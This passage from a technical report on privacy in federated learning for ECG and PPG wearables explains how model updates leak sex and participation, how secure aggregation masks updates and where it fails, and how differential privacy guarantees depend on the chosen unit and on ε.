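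However, the layers the phones still share may be the ones that leak most. Feng and colleagues ran their attack on one layer at a time. With one type of speech input, on the dataset of ten speakers, the attack identified speakers' sex with 94% accuracy from the first layer's update alone, 60% from the second's and 51% from the last's. Keeping the last two layers private would therefore have done almost nothing to stop this attack.

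Other models leak from different layers. In Wav2Vec2, Al-Ali and colleagues could infer age well from any layer, and they could infer emotion and the speech disorder better from some middle and later layers than from the whole model. A builder therefore can't assume a particular layer is safe to share, but can repeat the test on each layer's update separately.

Cardio-FL's phones share the first layer too. A more private version would train that layer on public ECGs and then freeze it on every phone. The layer's update would always be zero, so an attacker also couldn't use it to reconstruct the inputs exactly. The later layers could still leak information, so the builder would have to test them again.

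Sharing only part of the gradient doesn't help much. When Melis and colleagues had the parties exchange only 10% of it, the AUC for inferring the sex of a text's author fell from 0.93 to 0.90. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, made a related attack more accurate.

As with REAN's altered ECGs, the tester should retrain the attack after adding a defence. Li and colleagues attacked a model trained on census records, using as a defence a step that set the smallest 99% of the gradient's values to zero. The original attack's advantage fell to zero. When the attacker retrained the classifier on examples changed in the same way, the advantage was 0.78, compared with 0.94 without any defence.

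### Whether a person took part

When each client is one person's phone, the server operator often knows who took part because the phone signs in with an account. Participation is hidden from the operator only if clients are anonymous or each holds data from many people.

When a client holds many people's data, researchers usually test whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was in the training set. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) did this with four clients in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. A server that only observed the updates correctly judged whether a record was included 65% of the time for hospital discharge records and 84% of the time for photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker must already have the exact record, such as an ECG leaked from the hospital's files.

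*Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports up to 92% accuracy in detecting participation in a federation of wearables. The tests used five motion-sensor datasets with 8 to 36 people, each person acting as one client. The server operator had some windows of data from a target person and some from one or two others, ran them through the models that the target had returned, and trained a classifier on the outputs. The models were more confident about the target's own movements, so the classifier could pick out the target's remaining windows.

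After several rounds, the attack was 66% to 92% accurate, depending on the dataset and the network, compared with about 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy came from a network to which the researchers had added two common safeguards against overfitting as a defence. Each test involved only two or three people, including a single target, so the 92% result is weak evidence of how often the attack would work across a large group of users.

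Chen and colleagues use "membership inference" to mean working out whose window it is, given a model known to come from the target. The target's windows could come from the training data or from data the phone had set aside, so the test doesn't show whether someone's data were used for training. It is better evidence that a returned model can be used to identify its owner.

That matters if the clients are anonymous. Suppose the operator has a named ECG from Anna and wants to know whether she is one of the clients. Cardio-FL's model rebuilds heartbeats, and a copy trained on Anna's phone should rebuild hers unusually well. If the shared model's error on her ECG is 0.050 and three clients' models have errors of 0.049, 0.031 and 0.052, the second client is the best candidate. To find out how often this gives a wrong answer, the tester should repeat the comparison with ECGs from many people who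 didn't take part, and with recordings from another day.

Li and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which the attacker has data from five people and must identify which of them an update came from. For photographs of faces, the AUC was 0.89, and at a false positive rate of 1% the attack found 28% of the true matches. For emotional speech, the AUC was 0.68, perhaps because the inputs were chosen to capture emotion and contained little about identity.

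Jourdan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell from an update that its sender had joined an earlier round. Half of the users took part in a normal round, and then everyone trained the resulting model on new data. With private layers, the attacker's accuracy on MotionSense was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Private layers worked better against this attack than against the attack that inferred sex.

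### How far these results carry over to heart signals

Five searches of a preprint server found no study that tested whether updates from ECG or PPG models reveal sex, body weight or participation. The searches didn't cover medical databases, so such a study may exist. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested finished ECG models but not the updates. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) covers updates from motion sensors in vehicles and an attacker who tries to work out which client sent them.

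Heart models are likely to leak some information, because the attack doesn't depend on anything specific to motion or speech. It needs only a personal attribute that affects the signal and a model that adjusts to that attribute. The first condition holds, since both ECG and PPG reveal age and sex. The second probably holds too, since the embeddings from Kapsecker and Jonas's federated ECG model clustered by person.

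An update can't reveal more about someone's sex than the recordings used to compute it, apart from clues such as the device or the amount of data. If the best attack on a single short ECG is only moderately accurate, an update from that ECG would reveal no more. An update from a phone that trains on months of pulse recordings could reveal much more, because sex was almost perfectly predictable from Apple Watch data collected over many days.

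Several differences could still make the attack on a heart model weaker than the motion and speech results suggest:

- **Weaker effects on the signal.** Body weight changes how a person walks, and a phone in the pocket measures that directly. Its effect on a heartbeat may be smaller or easier to confuse with age.
- **Narrower inputs.** A model that receives only the timing of the beats has fewer clues to the wearer's sex.
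- **Earlier training.** A model that has already learned from many kinds of hearts may adjust in much the same way for men and women.
- **Real conditions.** In the motion datasets, people did the same few activities with a phone in the same pocket. Watch wearers differ in strap pressure, movement and hours of use, all of which add variation unrelated to sex.

Li and colleagues' finding that larger batches leak more also applies only partly to phones. When they inferred sex from tabular data, each batch contained records from different people of the same sex, so averaging removed the differences between individuals. A phone's batches all come from the same wearer, so averaging doesn't remove that person's peculiarities.

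An update from a hospital combines data from patients of both sexes and usually reveals little about any one patient's sex, but it may reveal the make-up of the group. In a test with medical claims data, Li and colleagues estimated which of six ranges contained the share of records of a given sex in a batch of 128, with an AUC of 0.78. A hospital that joins a federation could similarly disclose roughly how many of its patients have a particular condition. That would reveal more about the hospital than about any one patient, unless the condition is so rare that other people can guess who has it.

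## Hiding single updates with secure aggregation

Most of the attacks in the last two sections need a client's individual update, but federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server this sum without showing it the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version designed for phones, which often disconnect partway through a round.

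### How the masks cancel

Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 4. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to their value and the other subtracts it:

| Client | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +7 (with client 2), +2 (with client 3) | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | −7 (with client 1), +6 (with client 3) | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 (with client 1), −6 (with client 2) | −4 |

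The server adds 12, 4 and −4 and gets 12, which is also the sum of 3, 5 and 4. Each mask cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

In practice, the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If they run from 0 to 99, client 3 sends 96 instead of −4, and the total of 112 wraps around to 12. Each mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, so each message is too, and the server learns nothing about a client's value from a single message.

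Updates contain decimals, so clients first round them to whole numbers. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, used about 4 million levels for each number and a range of about 4 billion, so that the sum over 70 clients couldn't wrap around by accident. (EEG records the brain's electrical activity.)

A mask has to be as long as the update, but clients don't need to send each other whole masks. Each client publishes a public key through the server and keeps a matching private key. Each client in a pair combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret number, which the server can't work out. Both then use that number to start a random number generator, which gives them the same mask.

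The server can still weight clients by how much data they have. In the earlier example of federated averaging, the two clients would mask and send their weighted values, 300 × 2.0 = 600 and 100 × 4.0 = 400, and their numbers of recordings, 300 and 100. The server can recover only the totals, 1,000 for the weighted values and 400 for the recordings, and divides the first by the second to get 2.5.

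### When a watch goes offline

The masks cancel only if every message arrives. If client 3 goes offline before sending, the server gets 12 and 4, which add up to 16 instead of 8. The extra 8 comes from the masks of 2 and 6 that clients 1 and 2 share with client 3.

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for these masks, but they might go offline too. So before anyone sends an update, each client splits its private key into shares and gives one to every other client, encrypted so that the server can't read it. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, for example, a client can hide the number 5 as the height of the line 5 + 3*x* at *x* = 0, and hand out the heights 8, 11 and 14 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the 5, but one point doesn't narrow it down,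 because a line from any starting height can pass through that point.

This creates a problem if client 3 was only slow. Its message of −4 may arrive after the server has rebuilt the masks, and the server can then compute client 3's value as −4 + 2 + 6 = 4. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and also splits the secret that generates it into shares. If client 3's second mask is 9, it sends 5 instead of −4, and removing the shared masks leaves 13 instead of 4. For any one client, the others help the server remove either the shared masks, if that client went offline, or the second mask, if its message arrived, but never both.

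The threshold also determines how many clients can drop out. With 100 phones and a threshold of 67, the round fails if 34 go offline. A lower threshold would let more rounds finish, but the server operator would need fewer dishonest clients to collect enough shares. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a threshold just above half if no clients help the operator, and just above two-thirds if up to a third might. With a threshold of 67 and 33 dishonest phones out of 100, the sum would still include updates from at least 34 honest ones.

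### What it costs

With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without secure aggregation. The relative increase is larger for small models, because the keys and shares take up the same space regardless of the update's size. For Cardio-FL's 5,524 weights, the formula from Bonawitz and colleagues gives about 22 times as much data, but that is only about 250 kilobytes per phone per round.

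Dropouts mainly cost the server computing time. In a test with 100,000 numbers per update, each client needed less than two seconds of computing, while the server needed much longer if clients dropped out:

| Clients that dropped out | Server time, 500 clients | Server time, 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10% | 62 seconds | 181 seconds |
| 30% | 143 seconds | 414 seconds |

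If all 500 clients finish, the server has to recreate the second mask of each one, or 500 masks. If 50 drop out, it also has to recreate the masks they shared with each of the 450 remaining clients, which adds 22,500. Cardio-FL's updates are 18 times shorter than those in the test, so its times should be much lower.

Later protocols reduce this overhead. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* pairs each client with only some of the others, so the work per client grows far more slowly as clients join. In *LightSecAgg* (2021), the server rebuilds one combined mask for the clients that remain, instead of a separate mask for each client that left. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) proposes a single set-up, so that clients don't have to agree on masks again each round. Some new designs still need many messages. In *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic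 Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), every client sends a key to every other client, which means 999,000 keys for 1,000 clients.

### What secure aggregation protects

If the server follows the protocol, its operator learns nothing about a client's update beyond what the sum reveals. The operator can't run gradient inversion on one wearer's update or use it to infer the wearer's sex. Someone who later breaks into the server can't recover individual updates either, even from a complete log of the messages. The model is as accurate as it would be without secure aggregation, apart from small rounding errors.

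Secure aggregation also stops the operator from inspecting individual updates, even for legitimate reasons. The server can't group similar clients, as FedCluster does, or easily find a client whose faulty sensor is spoiling the model.

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher et al., 2026) tested this protection against membership inference. Four hospitals with a total of 79 patients trained a model that turns MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. The attacker ran the server, already had patients' scans, and tried to identify which scans each hospital had used for training. The attacker computed the gradient for a scan and checked how closely it matched each hospital's update. The attack's AUC was 0.92 to 0.99 without secure aggregation. With secure aggregation, it fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 for the four hospitals, and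 the quality of the synthetic scans barely changed.

Raggio and colleagues describe these results as near random, but an AUC of 0.23 is well below chance, and an attacker who reversed the answers would get 0.77. That hospital had only 15 patients, so the result may be a fluke, but it could also mean that some information still leaks. The attack was also designed for individual updates, and the researchers didn't adapt it to sums. An attacker could instead compare a scan's gradient with the sum to find out whether any of the four hospitals had used the scan. The study shows that secure aggregation stops this attack, but it doesn't show that the sum is safe from other attacks.

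Rajabi and Toorani tested secure aggregation on EEG data, which is closer to heart data, with 10, 40 and 70 simulated hospitals. Training still worked, but extra checks against a dishonest server added computing, traffic and time. Rajabi and Toorani don't claim to protect the finished model. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* describes a system that doesn't use secure aggregation. Its server can access every client's update, so privacy depends entirely on added noise.

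### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation doesn't change the sum of the updates or the finished model, so it doesn't limit what someone can learn from them. Limiting that requires other methods, such as adding noise for differential privacy.

The sum protects people poorly if the group is small. If only two clients take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. In the example with three clients, a server operator working with clients 1 and 2 can calculate client 3's update as 12 − 3 − 5 = 4. Wu's proposal to average updates within a household has the same problem. Secure aggregation could stop the home hub from seeing each relative's update, but in a household of two, whoever controls the hub could still subtract their own update to get the other person's.

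An attacker may be able to recover training data from a small group's summed updates without subtracting anything. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions, found that a malicious server could still run a gradient inversion attack on summed updates. It warns that sums may carry enough information for this when there are few clients, as in a federation of hospitals.

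A large group can also give poor protection if one person has most of the data, because that person's update dominates the weighted sum. The server can't detect this, so each phone should cap the number of windows it counts toward its weight. The builder should also repeat the reconstruction and attribute tests on sums from groups of the planned size.

### Separating one client from many sums

Even if every group is large enough, an attacker can learn about individuals by comparing sums from different groups. Suppose clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, 1 and 3 in the next, and 2 and 3 in the third. With the same values as before, the sums are 8, 7 and 9. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 6, which is twice client 1's value. Real updates change between rounds, so the attacker gets only an estimate, but it becomes more accurate with more rounds.

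Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz used this idea in an attack that a server can run while following the protocol (*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, 2023). They simulated 50 clients training on small images for 300 rounds, with 10 taking part in each round. Five clients had a particular image in their training data, and the attacker tried to identify those five clients. The attacker had that image, thousands of similar ones, and a list of who took part in each round.

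For each round, the attacker trained a classifier to score how likely it was that an update came from data that included the image. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the update, so the score for a sum of updates equals the sum of their scores. The attacker can therefore estimate each client's score from the totals, much as in the example with three clients.

In two of the tests, the attack's best F1 scores were 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.18 for flagging all 50 clients. The attack needed about 100 rounds to work well, and it got weaker with more clients or more data per client.

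A heart study with 50 wearers and hundreds of rounds would closely resemble this test. A watch maker with a million customers would be much safer, because the attack needs at least as many rounds as there are clients. The attack also needs the group of participants to change between rounds. In Kapsecker and Jonas's experiment, all 20 devices took part in every round, so comparing sums wouldn't have separated their updates. But if one watch often dropped out, the sums with and without it would begin to reveal its updates. Kerkouche and colleagues didn't try to infer sex or illness. Either might be easier to detect than a single image, because it can affect every update a person sends.

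### When the server alters the model

Secure aggregation correctly adds up whatever the clients send, but it doesn't check that the model they were asked to train is safe. *MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that exploits this. A dishonest server sends out altered models that make the sum expose one hospital's update in a form the server's operator can easily turn back into patient records.

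In a test with five clients, the attack recovered 95% of the chest X-rays in a batch of 100 and 81% in a batch of 500, each in less than ten seconds. It also recovered about 76% of the texts in batches of 100 medical abstracts. Increasing the number of clients from 5 to 25 made no difference, and more local training reduced the attack's success only slightly. The obstacles that can defeat an honest-but-curious server therefore give little protection against this attack. Shi and colleagues didn't test heart signals, but an ECG is unlikely to be harder to recover, because an eight-second ECG at 250 Hz has 2,000 measurements, while each of these X-rays has about 50,000 pixels.

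### Minimum groups, model checks and trusted hardware

Clients can refuse to help remove the masks unless a minimum number of them remain in the round. This protection assumes that most of them are real and independent. An operator who adds 99 fake phones to a round with one real phone can subtract the fake updates from the total to get the real one. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues assume that a trusted third party vouches for each client's key. If the watch maker runs both the server and the register of keys, customers still have to trust the watch maker.

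A minimum group size doesn't stop the MedLeak attack, because the other clients take part but add nothing useful to the sum. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore applies the minimum to each number in the update. The server sees a number only if enough honest clients contributed to it, even if the server has altered the model. However, the method reveals which numbers in each client's update are zero, and it isn't designed to prevent attribute inference.

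Shi and colleagues suggest that clients check the model's structure and weights before training. Phones could compare a short fingerprint of the model to make sure they all received the same one. This would detect a server that sends one phone a different model, but not a server that sends every phone the same harmful model. An altered model is also hard to recognise in the first round, when the weights are normally random.

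Clients could instead check how the server produced each new model. In two versions of Rajabi and Toorani's system, a separate organisation, the notary, publishes a random starting number in each round. Every client uses it to generate the same list of random multipliers, multiplies each number in its update by the matching multiplier, and sends the notary the total. If the server has summed the updates correctly, applying the same multipliers to its sum and adding up the results gives the same number as adding up the clients' totals, which the notary does. A phone could then add the verified sum to the previous model and compare the result with the new model it receives.

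This assumes that the notary is honest and that the first model was safe, so the builder could publish that model for outside experts to inspect. Kerkouche and colleagues note that other cryptographic checks can also detect a server that manipulates the model. These checks don't reduce accuracy, but they need more computing and don't stop the researchers' own attack, which works with an unaltered model.

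**Trusted hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area and prove to outsiders which program it is. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) suggests using such hardware for the first exchange of keys, when a dishonest server could otherwise pose as other clients. The program for this step is small enough for outsiders to audit. In principle, the hardware could also add up the updates and produce the next model, so that the operator couldn't alter it. Users would then have to trust the chip's maker, the security of the protected area and whoever checked the program.

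## Limiting leakage with differential privacy

Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the updates and the finished model can leak information. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this leak. The training software adds enough random noise that removing any one unit of data would barely change the probability of getting a given model. A unit can be a single recording or everything from one person. Wearables record the same person many times, so a guarantee that covers only single recordings may do little to protect that person.

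### What ε and δ promise

Imagine training a model twice, once with a particular ECG in the data and once without it. Because of the noise, each run could produce many different models. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the noisy training procedure, and $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one ECG.

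Leaving δ aside, no outcome can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the ECG in the training data as without it. For ε = 4, this factor is about 55, so someone who studies the model can raise their estimate of the odds that the ECG was included by at most that factor. An insurer who starts with a suspicion of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, can end with odds of at most 55 to 99, a probability of about 36%.

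| ε | Largest factor in the odds | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 99.997% | almost 100% |

These ceilings hold even if the attacker has every other recording in the training data, so real attacks usually achieve less. An attack's true positive rate also can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most 5.5% of participants when ε = 4, while ε = 8 sets no limit. The requirement drafted earlier, that a server operator must not identify more than 1% of participants at that false positive rate, needs an ε of about 2.3 or less, with the person as the unit.

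The δ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each recording with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition. With 6,294 recordings, it would publish an average of 0.06 recordings if δ = 0.00001 and one if δ = 1/6,294, so builders should set δ well below one divided by the number of units.

Nothing an attacker does afterwards can weaken differential privacy's guarantee. REAN's altered ECGs lack this protection, because an attacker could identify them again after retraining a classifier. But differential privacy limits only what a person's data add to the model. If a model learns from thousands of volunteers how an ECG reveals heart failure, an insurer can still use it to look for heart failure in the ECG of someone who never took part.

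### Training with noise, step by step

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Measure the length of each gradient, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the length exceeds a threshold $C$, scale the gradient down to $C$. This is called clipping.
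3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
5. Divide by the batch size $B$ and update the weights as usual.
6. Record how much of the privacy budget ε this step has used.

As a formula, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B} \left( \sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

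Suppose $C$ is 1 and a batch has two gradients, (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has a length of 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has a length of 0.5 and stays as it is. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise happens to be (−0.4, 0.3), the noisy sum is (0.5, 1.5), and dividing by two gives (0.25, 0.75).

Clipping ensures that one heartbeat, however unusual, can shift the sum by at most $C$. Without this limit, no fixed level of noise would be sure to hide the heartbeat's effect. The noise in the sum doesn't depend on the batch size, so it is smaller relative to the sum when the batch is larger.

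Each training step reveals a little more about the data, and privacy accounting tracks the total. The simplest method adds up the ε of each step, but this overstates the total. Modern methods account for the fact that noise from different steps partly cancels and that a random batch usually leaves out any given example. Developers normally choose the final ε first and use software to find the $\sigma$ that achieves it. The budget also covers later training on the same data. If a watch maker retrains each year on the same customers' recordings with ε = 4 each time, simple addition gives a total of 20 after five years.

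### Who adds the noise

The server can add noise after summing the updates. This needs the least noise, but whoever runs the server sees the updates without noise, so the privacy guarantee holds only against people who see the resulting model.

Alternatively, each client can add enough noise to protect its own data before sending anything, so the guarantee also holds against the server operator. But the noise accumulates. If protecting the sum takes noise with a standard deviation of 10, and 100 clients each add that much, the combined noise has a standard deviation of 10 × √100 = 100.

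Secure aggregation makes a compromise possible. Because the server sees only the sum, each of the 100 clients can add noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the required 10 in total. If 33 clients drop out, the total is only 8.2, so each client should add somewhat more than the minimum. *E-MagDiP* (2026), a system for brain recordings, also reduces each participant's noise with the square root of the number of participants. In its user study, a four-way classifier was right 69.4% of the time with noise and 72.5% without.

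### Noisy federated training on PTB-XL

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* tests the second arrangement, in which each client protects its own data. The researchers took 6,294 normal ten-second ECGs from PTB-XL, the public collection of hospital recordings, and divided them among ten simulated hospitals. The largest had 2,045 recordings and the smallest 27. Each hospital trained an autoencoder for 50 rounds, with five epochs in each. Like Kapsecker and Jonas's model, the autoencoder flags ECGs that it rebuilds badly.

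Without noise, the best federated model had an AUC of 0.782. The researchers then tested two types of autoencoder at four levels of privacy, with $C$ = 1 and δ = 0.00001:

| ε | AUC, convolutional autoencoder | AUC, variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.731 | 0.741 |
| 24 | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| 8 | 0.616 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

The noise-free results in this comparison are lower than the 0.782 reported elsewhere in the paper, and the researchers don't explain why. Regardless, most of the drop in performance occurs by ε = 24, which still allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 26 billion.

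The models trained at ε = 4 and ε = 1 also have the same sensitivity (7.3%) and specificity (97.6%). The researchers call 0.610 a "utility floor" and explain that the noise there overwhelms the gradient, so the model rebuilds every ECG as roughly the population average. They scaled the recordings so that this average is close to zero, which means the model is probably just flagging ECGs with unusually large swings, something software could do without training on anyone's data.

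The researchers recommend ε = 4, partly because lowering ε further doesn't improve accuracy. But it doesn't reduce accuracy in this comparison either, and ε = 1 gives much stronger privacy. In a separate test, the variational autoencoder scored 0.619 at ε = 4 and 0.610 at ε = 1, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers also describe halving ε from 8 to 4 as doubling the guarantee, although it cuts the largest factor by which the odds can change from 2,981 to 55. They call ε = 4 consistent with HIPAA's Safe Harbor guidance, but that guidance contains no threshold for ε.

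Noise harms training severely when there is little data, as the smallest hospital's case shows. Its 27 recordings fit in one batch, so each of its 250 training steps uses all of them, and random batches add no privacy. To reach ε = 4, it would need a $\sigma$ of roughly 17. The sum of its clipped gradients has a length of at most 27, while the noise would add a typical error of roughly 17 to each of the sum's more than a million numbers.

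The results for pooled training, which should show what federation itself costs, differ within the paper:

| Model | Pooled AUC | Other pooled AUC | Federated AUC, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.764 | 0.795 | 0.782 |
| Variational | 0.596 | 0.747 | 0.743 to 0.761 |

The claim that federated training matches or beats pooled training depends on using the lower figures for pooled training. Against the higher figure, the convolutional model loses 0.013 through federation instead of gaining 0.018. For the variational model, embedding size may explain the gap between the two pooled figures, since the model that scored 0.596 had an embedding of 32 numbers and the one that scored 0.747 had 128. The reported gain of 0.165 therefore reflects a poor pooled model more than a benefit of federation.

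### Earlier results on ECGs and stress signals

Noise reduces accuracy less when there is more data. In *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy Techniques on Multi-hospital Population-scale Electrocardiogram Data*, Agrawal, Kalmady and colleagues (2024) used 1,565,849 ECGs from 243,128 patients at seven hospitals in Alberta, Canada. They used DP-SGD with batches of 512 to train a model that predicts ten diagnoses, including heart failure and type 2 diabetes, and found a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The PTB-XL study reported an AUC of about 0.81 with noise.

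The PTB-XL study suggests that models trained on diagnoses tolerate noise better than autoencoders because their gradients carry a stronger signal. The amount of data could matter just as much, since the Alberta hospitals had about 119 times as many training recordings.

Other studies keep their accuracy by accepting a large ε. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an ε of about 13.4 for clients with about 6,000 records each and describes this choice as "utility-prioritized". An ε of that size allows the odds to change by a factor of up to about 660,000. Bokhari (2025), in *Fusion of Personalized Federated Learning (PFL) with Differential Privacy (DP) Learning*, reports 93.71% accuracy at classifying heart rhythms in 10,646 ECGs with noise added locally. The abstract doesn't give ε, which is needed to judge how much privacy the method provides at that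 accuracy.

For wearables, the closest evidence comes from Can (2024), in *Balancing Between Privacy and Utility for Affect Recognition Using Multitask Learning*. The model had two outputs, one for whether the wearer was stressed and one for who the wearer was. Can added noise to the layers that recognise identity, and tested the model on two datasets, WESAD with 15 people and VERBIO with 55. These are the results of federated training at ε = 15:

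| Data | Stress, no noise | Stress, with noise | Identity, no noise | Identity, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD, ECG | 93.4% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 68.2% |
| WESAD, PPG | 96.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 55.0% |
| WESAD, all sensors | 95.6% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 47.0% |
| VERBIO, PPG | 89.0% | 85.0% | 80.9% | 48.6% |
| VERBIO, all sensors | 94.0% | 90.9% | 88.9% | 38.5% |

The noise lowered stress-detection performance by only two to six percentage points and made identifying people much harder. But the 47% identification rate is still far above the 7% expected from guessing among 15 people, and the ECG remained the easiest of these signals to identify people from.

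The test also favours the defence. Noise in the identity layers damages the model's own identity output, but an attacker could train a new classifier on the layers that both tasks share, which Can didn't test. A stress app doesn't need to recognise its wearer, so its developer could leave out the identity output without adding noise. The identity information that remains in the shared layers is the harder problem.

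### One recording or one person

In the PTB-XL study, the guarantee covers a single recording. The researchers state this clearly, but a patient reading "ε = 4" would probably assume that it covers everything they contributed. If one person has two recordings in the data, removing that person means removing both. Each removal can change the odds by a factor of about 55, so together they can change them by a factor of about 2,981, which doubles ε to 8. The allowance for failure, δ, also grows from 0.00001 to about 0.00056.

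| Recordings from one person | ε for that person | Largest factor in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 55 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,981 |
| 6 | 24 | 26 billion |
| 8,640 | 34,560 | No practical limit |

Agrawal and colleagues explain differential privacy with the example of adding "Mr. Smith's data" to a dataset, but their training method limits the influence of any single ECG rather than all of a patient's ECGs together. Most patients in PTB-XL have only one recording, so the guarantee for each ECG is nearly a guarantee for each patient. In the Alberta data, the average patient has more than six, which makes the guarantee for each patient much weaker.

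A guarantee per recording means little for wearables, because one day of continuous ECG, cut into ten-second windows, gives 8,640 units. To guarantee ε = 4 for that day under the simple rule, the builder would need an ε of about 0.0005 per window. A model that works on single beats, as Cardio-FL does, has more than ten times as many units.

A large total is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an attack would succeed. But there is reason to expect one to, because a phone's windows all come from the same wearer, and whatever they have in common adds up. Suppose that, after clipping with $C$ = 1, every window from a woman adds 0.1 to one number in the gradient and every window from a man subtracts 0.1. With $\sigma$ = 1, the noise easily hides a single window. But a batch of 32 windows shifts the number by 3.2, which stands out from the noise. Over 30 steps, the shifts add up to 96,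 while the noise grows only to about 5.5. The noise hides whether a particular window was in the batch, but it doesn't hide the wearer's sex, and it might not hide the typical shape of their heartbeat either.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models for each setting on real medical data and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a given patient's data were in the training set. When noise was added to protect each recording at ε = 1, the attack did better on some patients than the guarantee for one recording would allow. Those patients had contributed more than one recording, so the result doesn't contradict the guarantee.

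In the second study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) compared per-recording and per-patient privacy guarantees on two large ECG collections, MIMIC-ECG and the Harvard-Emory ECG Database. They trained each model on the older ECGs of a random half of the patients, then tested whether its predictions for a patient's later ECGs depended on whether that patient was in the training data.

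With noise per recording, they still found such changes in a substantial share of ECGs at ε = 1. At the weakest settings, the largest changes in predicted probability exceeded 40 percentage points. With noise per patient, they found almost none. In MIMIC-ECG, inclusion affected no later ECGs at ε = 1, 10 or 100 and only two at ε = 1,000. In the Harvard-Emory data, it affected none at any of these settings.

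At ε = 1,000 the formal guarantee is worthless, yet the noise removed nearly every trace that this test could detect. At ε = 1 per recording the guarantee sounds strong, but the test detected more traces. The choice of unit therefore had a larger effect than a thousandfold change in ε. A better attack might still find something at ε = 1,000, so a builder shouldn't rely on such a test alone.

### Protecting a whole person

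If each client is one person's phone, the builder can protect the person by treating the whole update as the unit:

1. Each phone trains as usual, for as many steps as it likes, and computes the change in its weights.
2. If the length of this change exceeds $C$, the phone scales it down to $C$.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ on every number.
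4. The server divides the result by the number of phones it expected in the round.

With $C$ = 2, for example, an update of (6, 8) has a length of 10, and the phone shrinks it to (1.2, 1.6). The phone applies the same limit whether the update came from 30 windows or 8,640. The server also can't give more weight to phones with more data, as federated averaging normally does, unless it caps the weight and adds noise to match.

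Can describes this kind of clipping and calls the protection "user-level", but in the tests a client didn't always correspond to one person. One test divided the data from 15 people among 20 clients. If a person's recordings are split among several clients, each client's guarantee covers only part of that person's data. The same thing happens if someone registers a new watch under a second account.

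The cost depends on how many people take part. Cardio-FL's encoder and decoder have 5,524 weights. If each receives noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, the total noise has a length of about 74 $\sigma C$, because √5,524 ≈ 74. Dividing by the number of phones gives the noise in the average update. The table compares this with $C$, the greatest length the average can have, for $\sigma$ = 1:

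| Phones in the round | Noise added once to the sum | Full noise added by every phone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7 times $C$ | 17 times $C$ |
| 1,000 | 0.07 times $C$ | 2.4 times $C$ |
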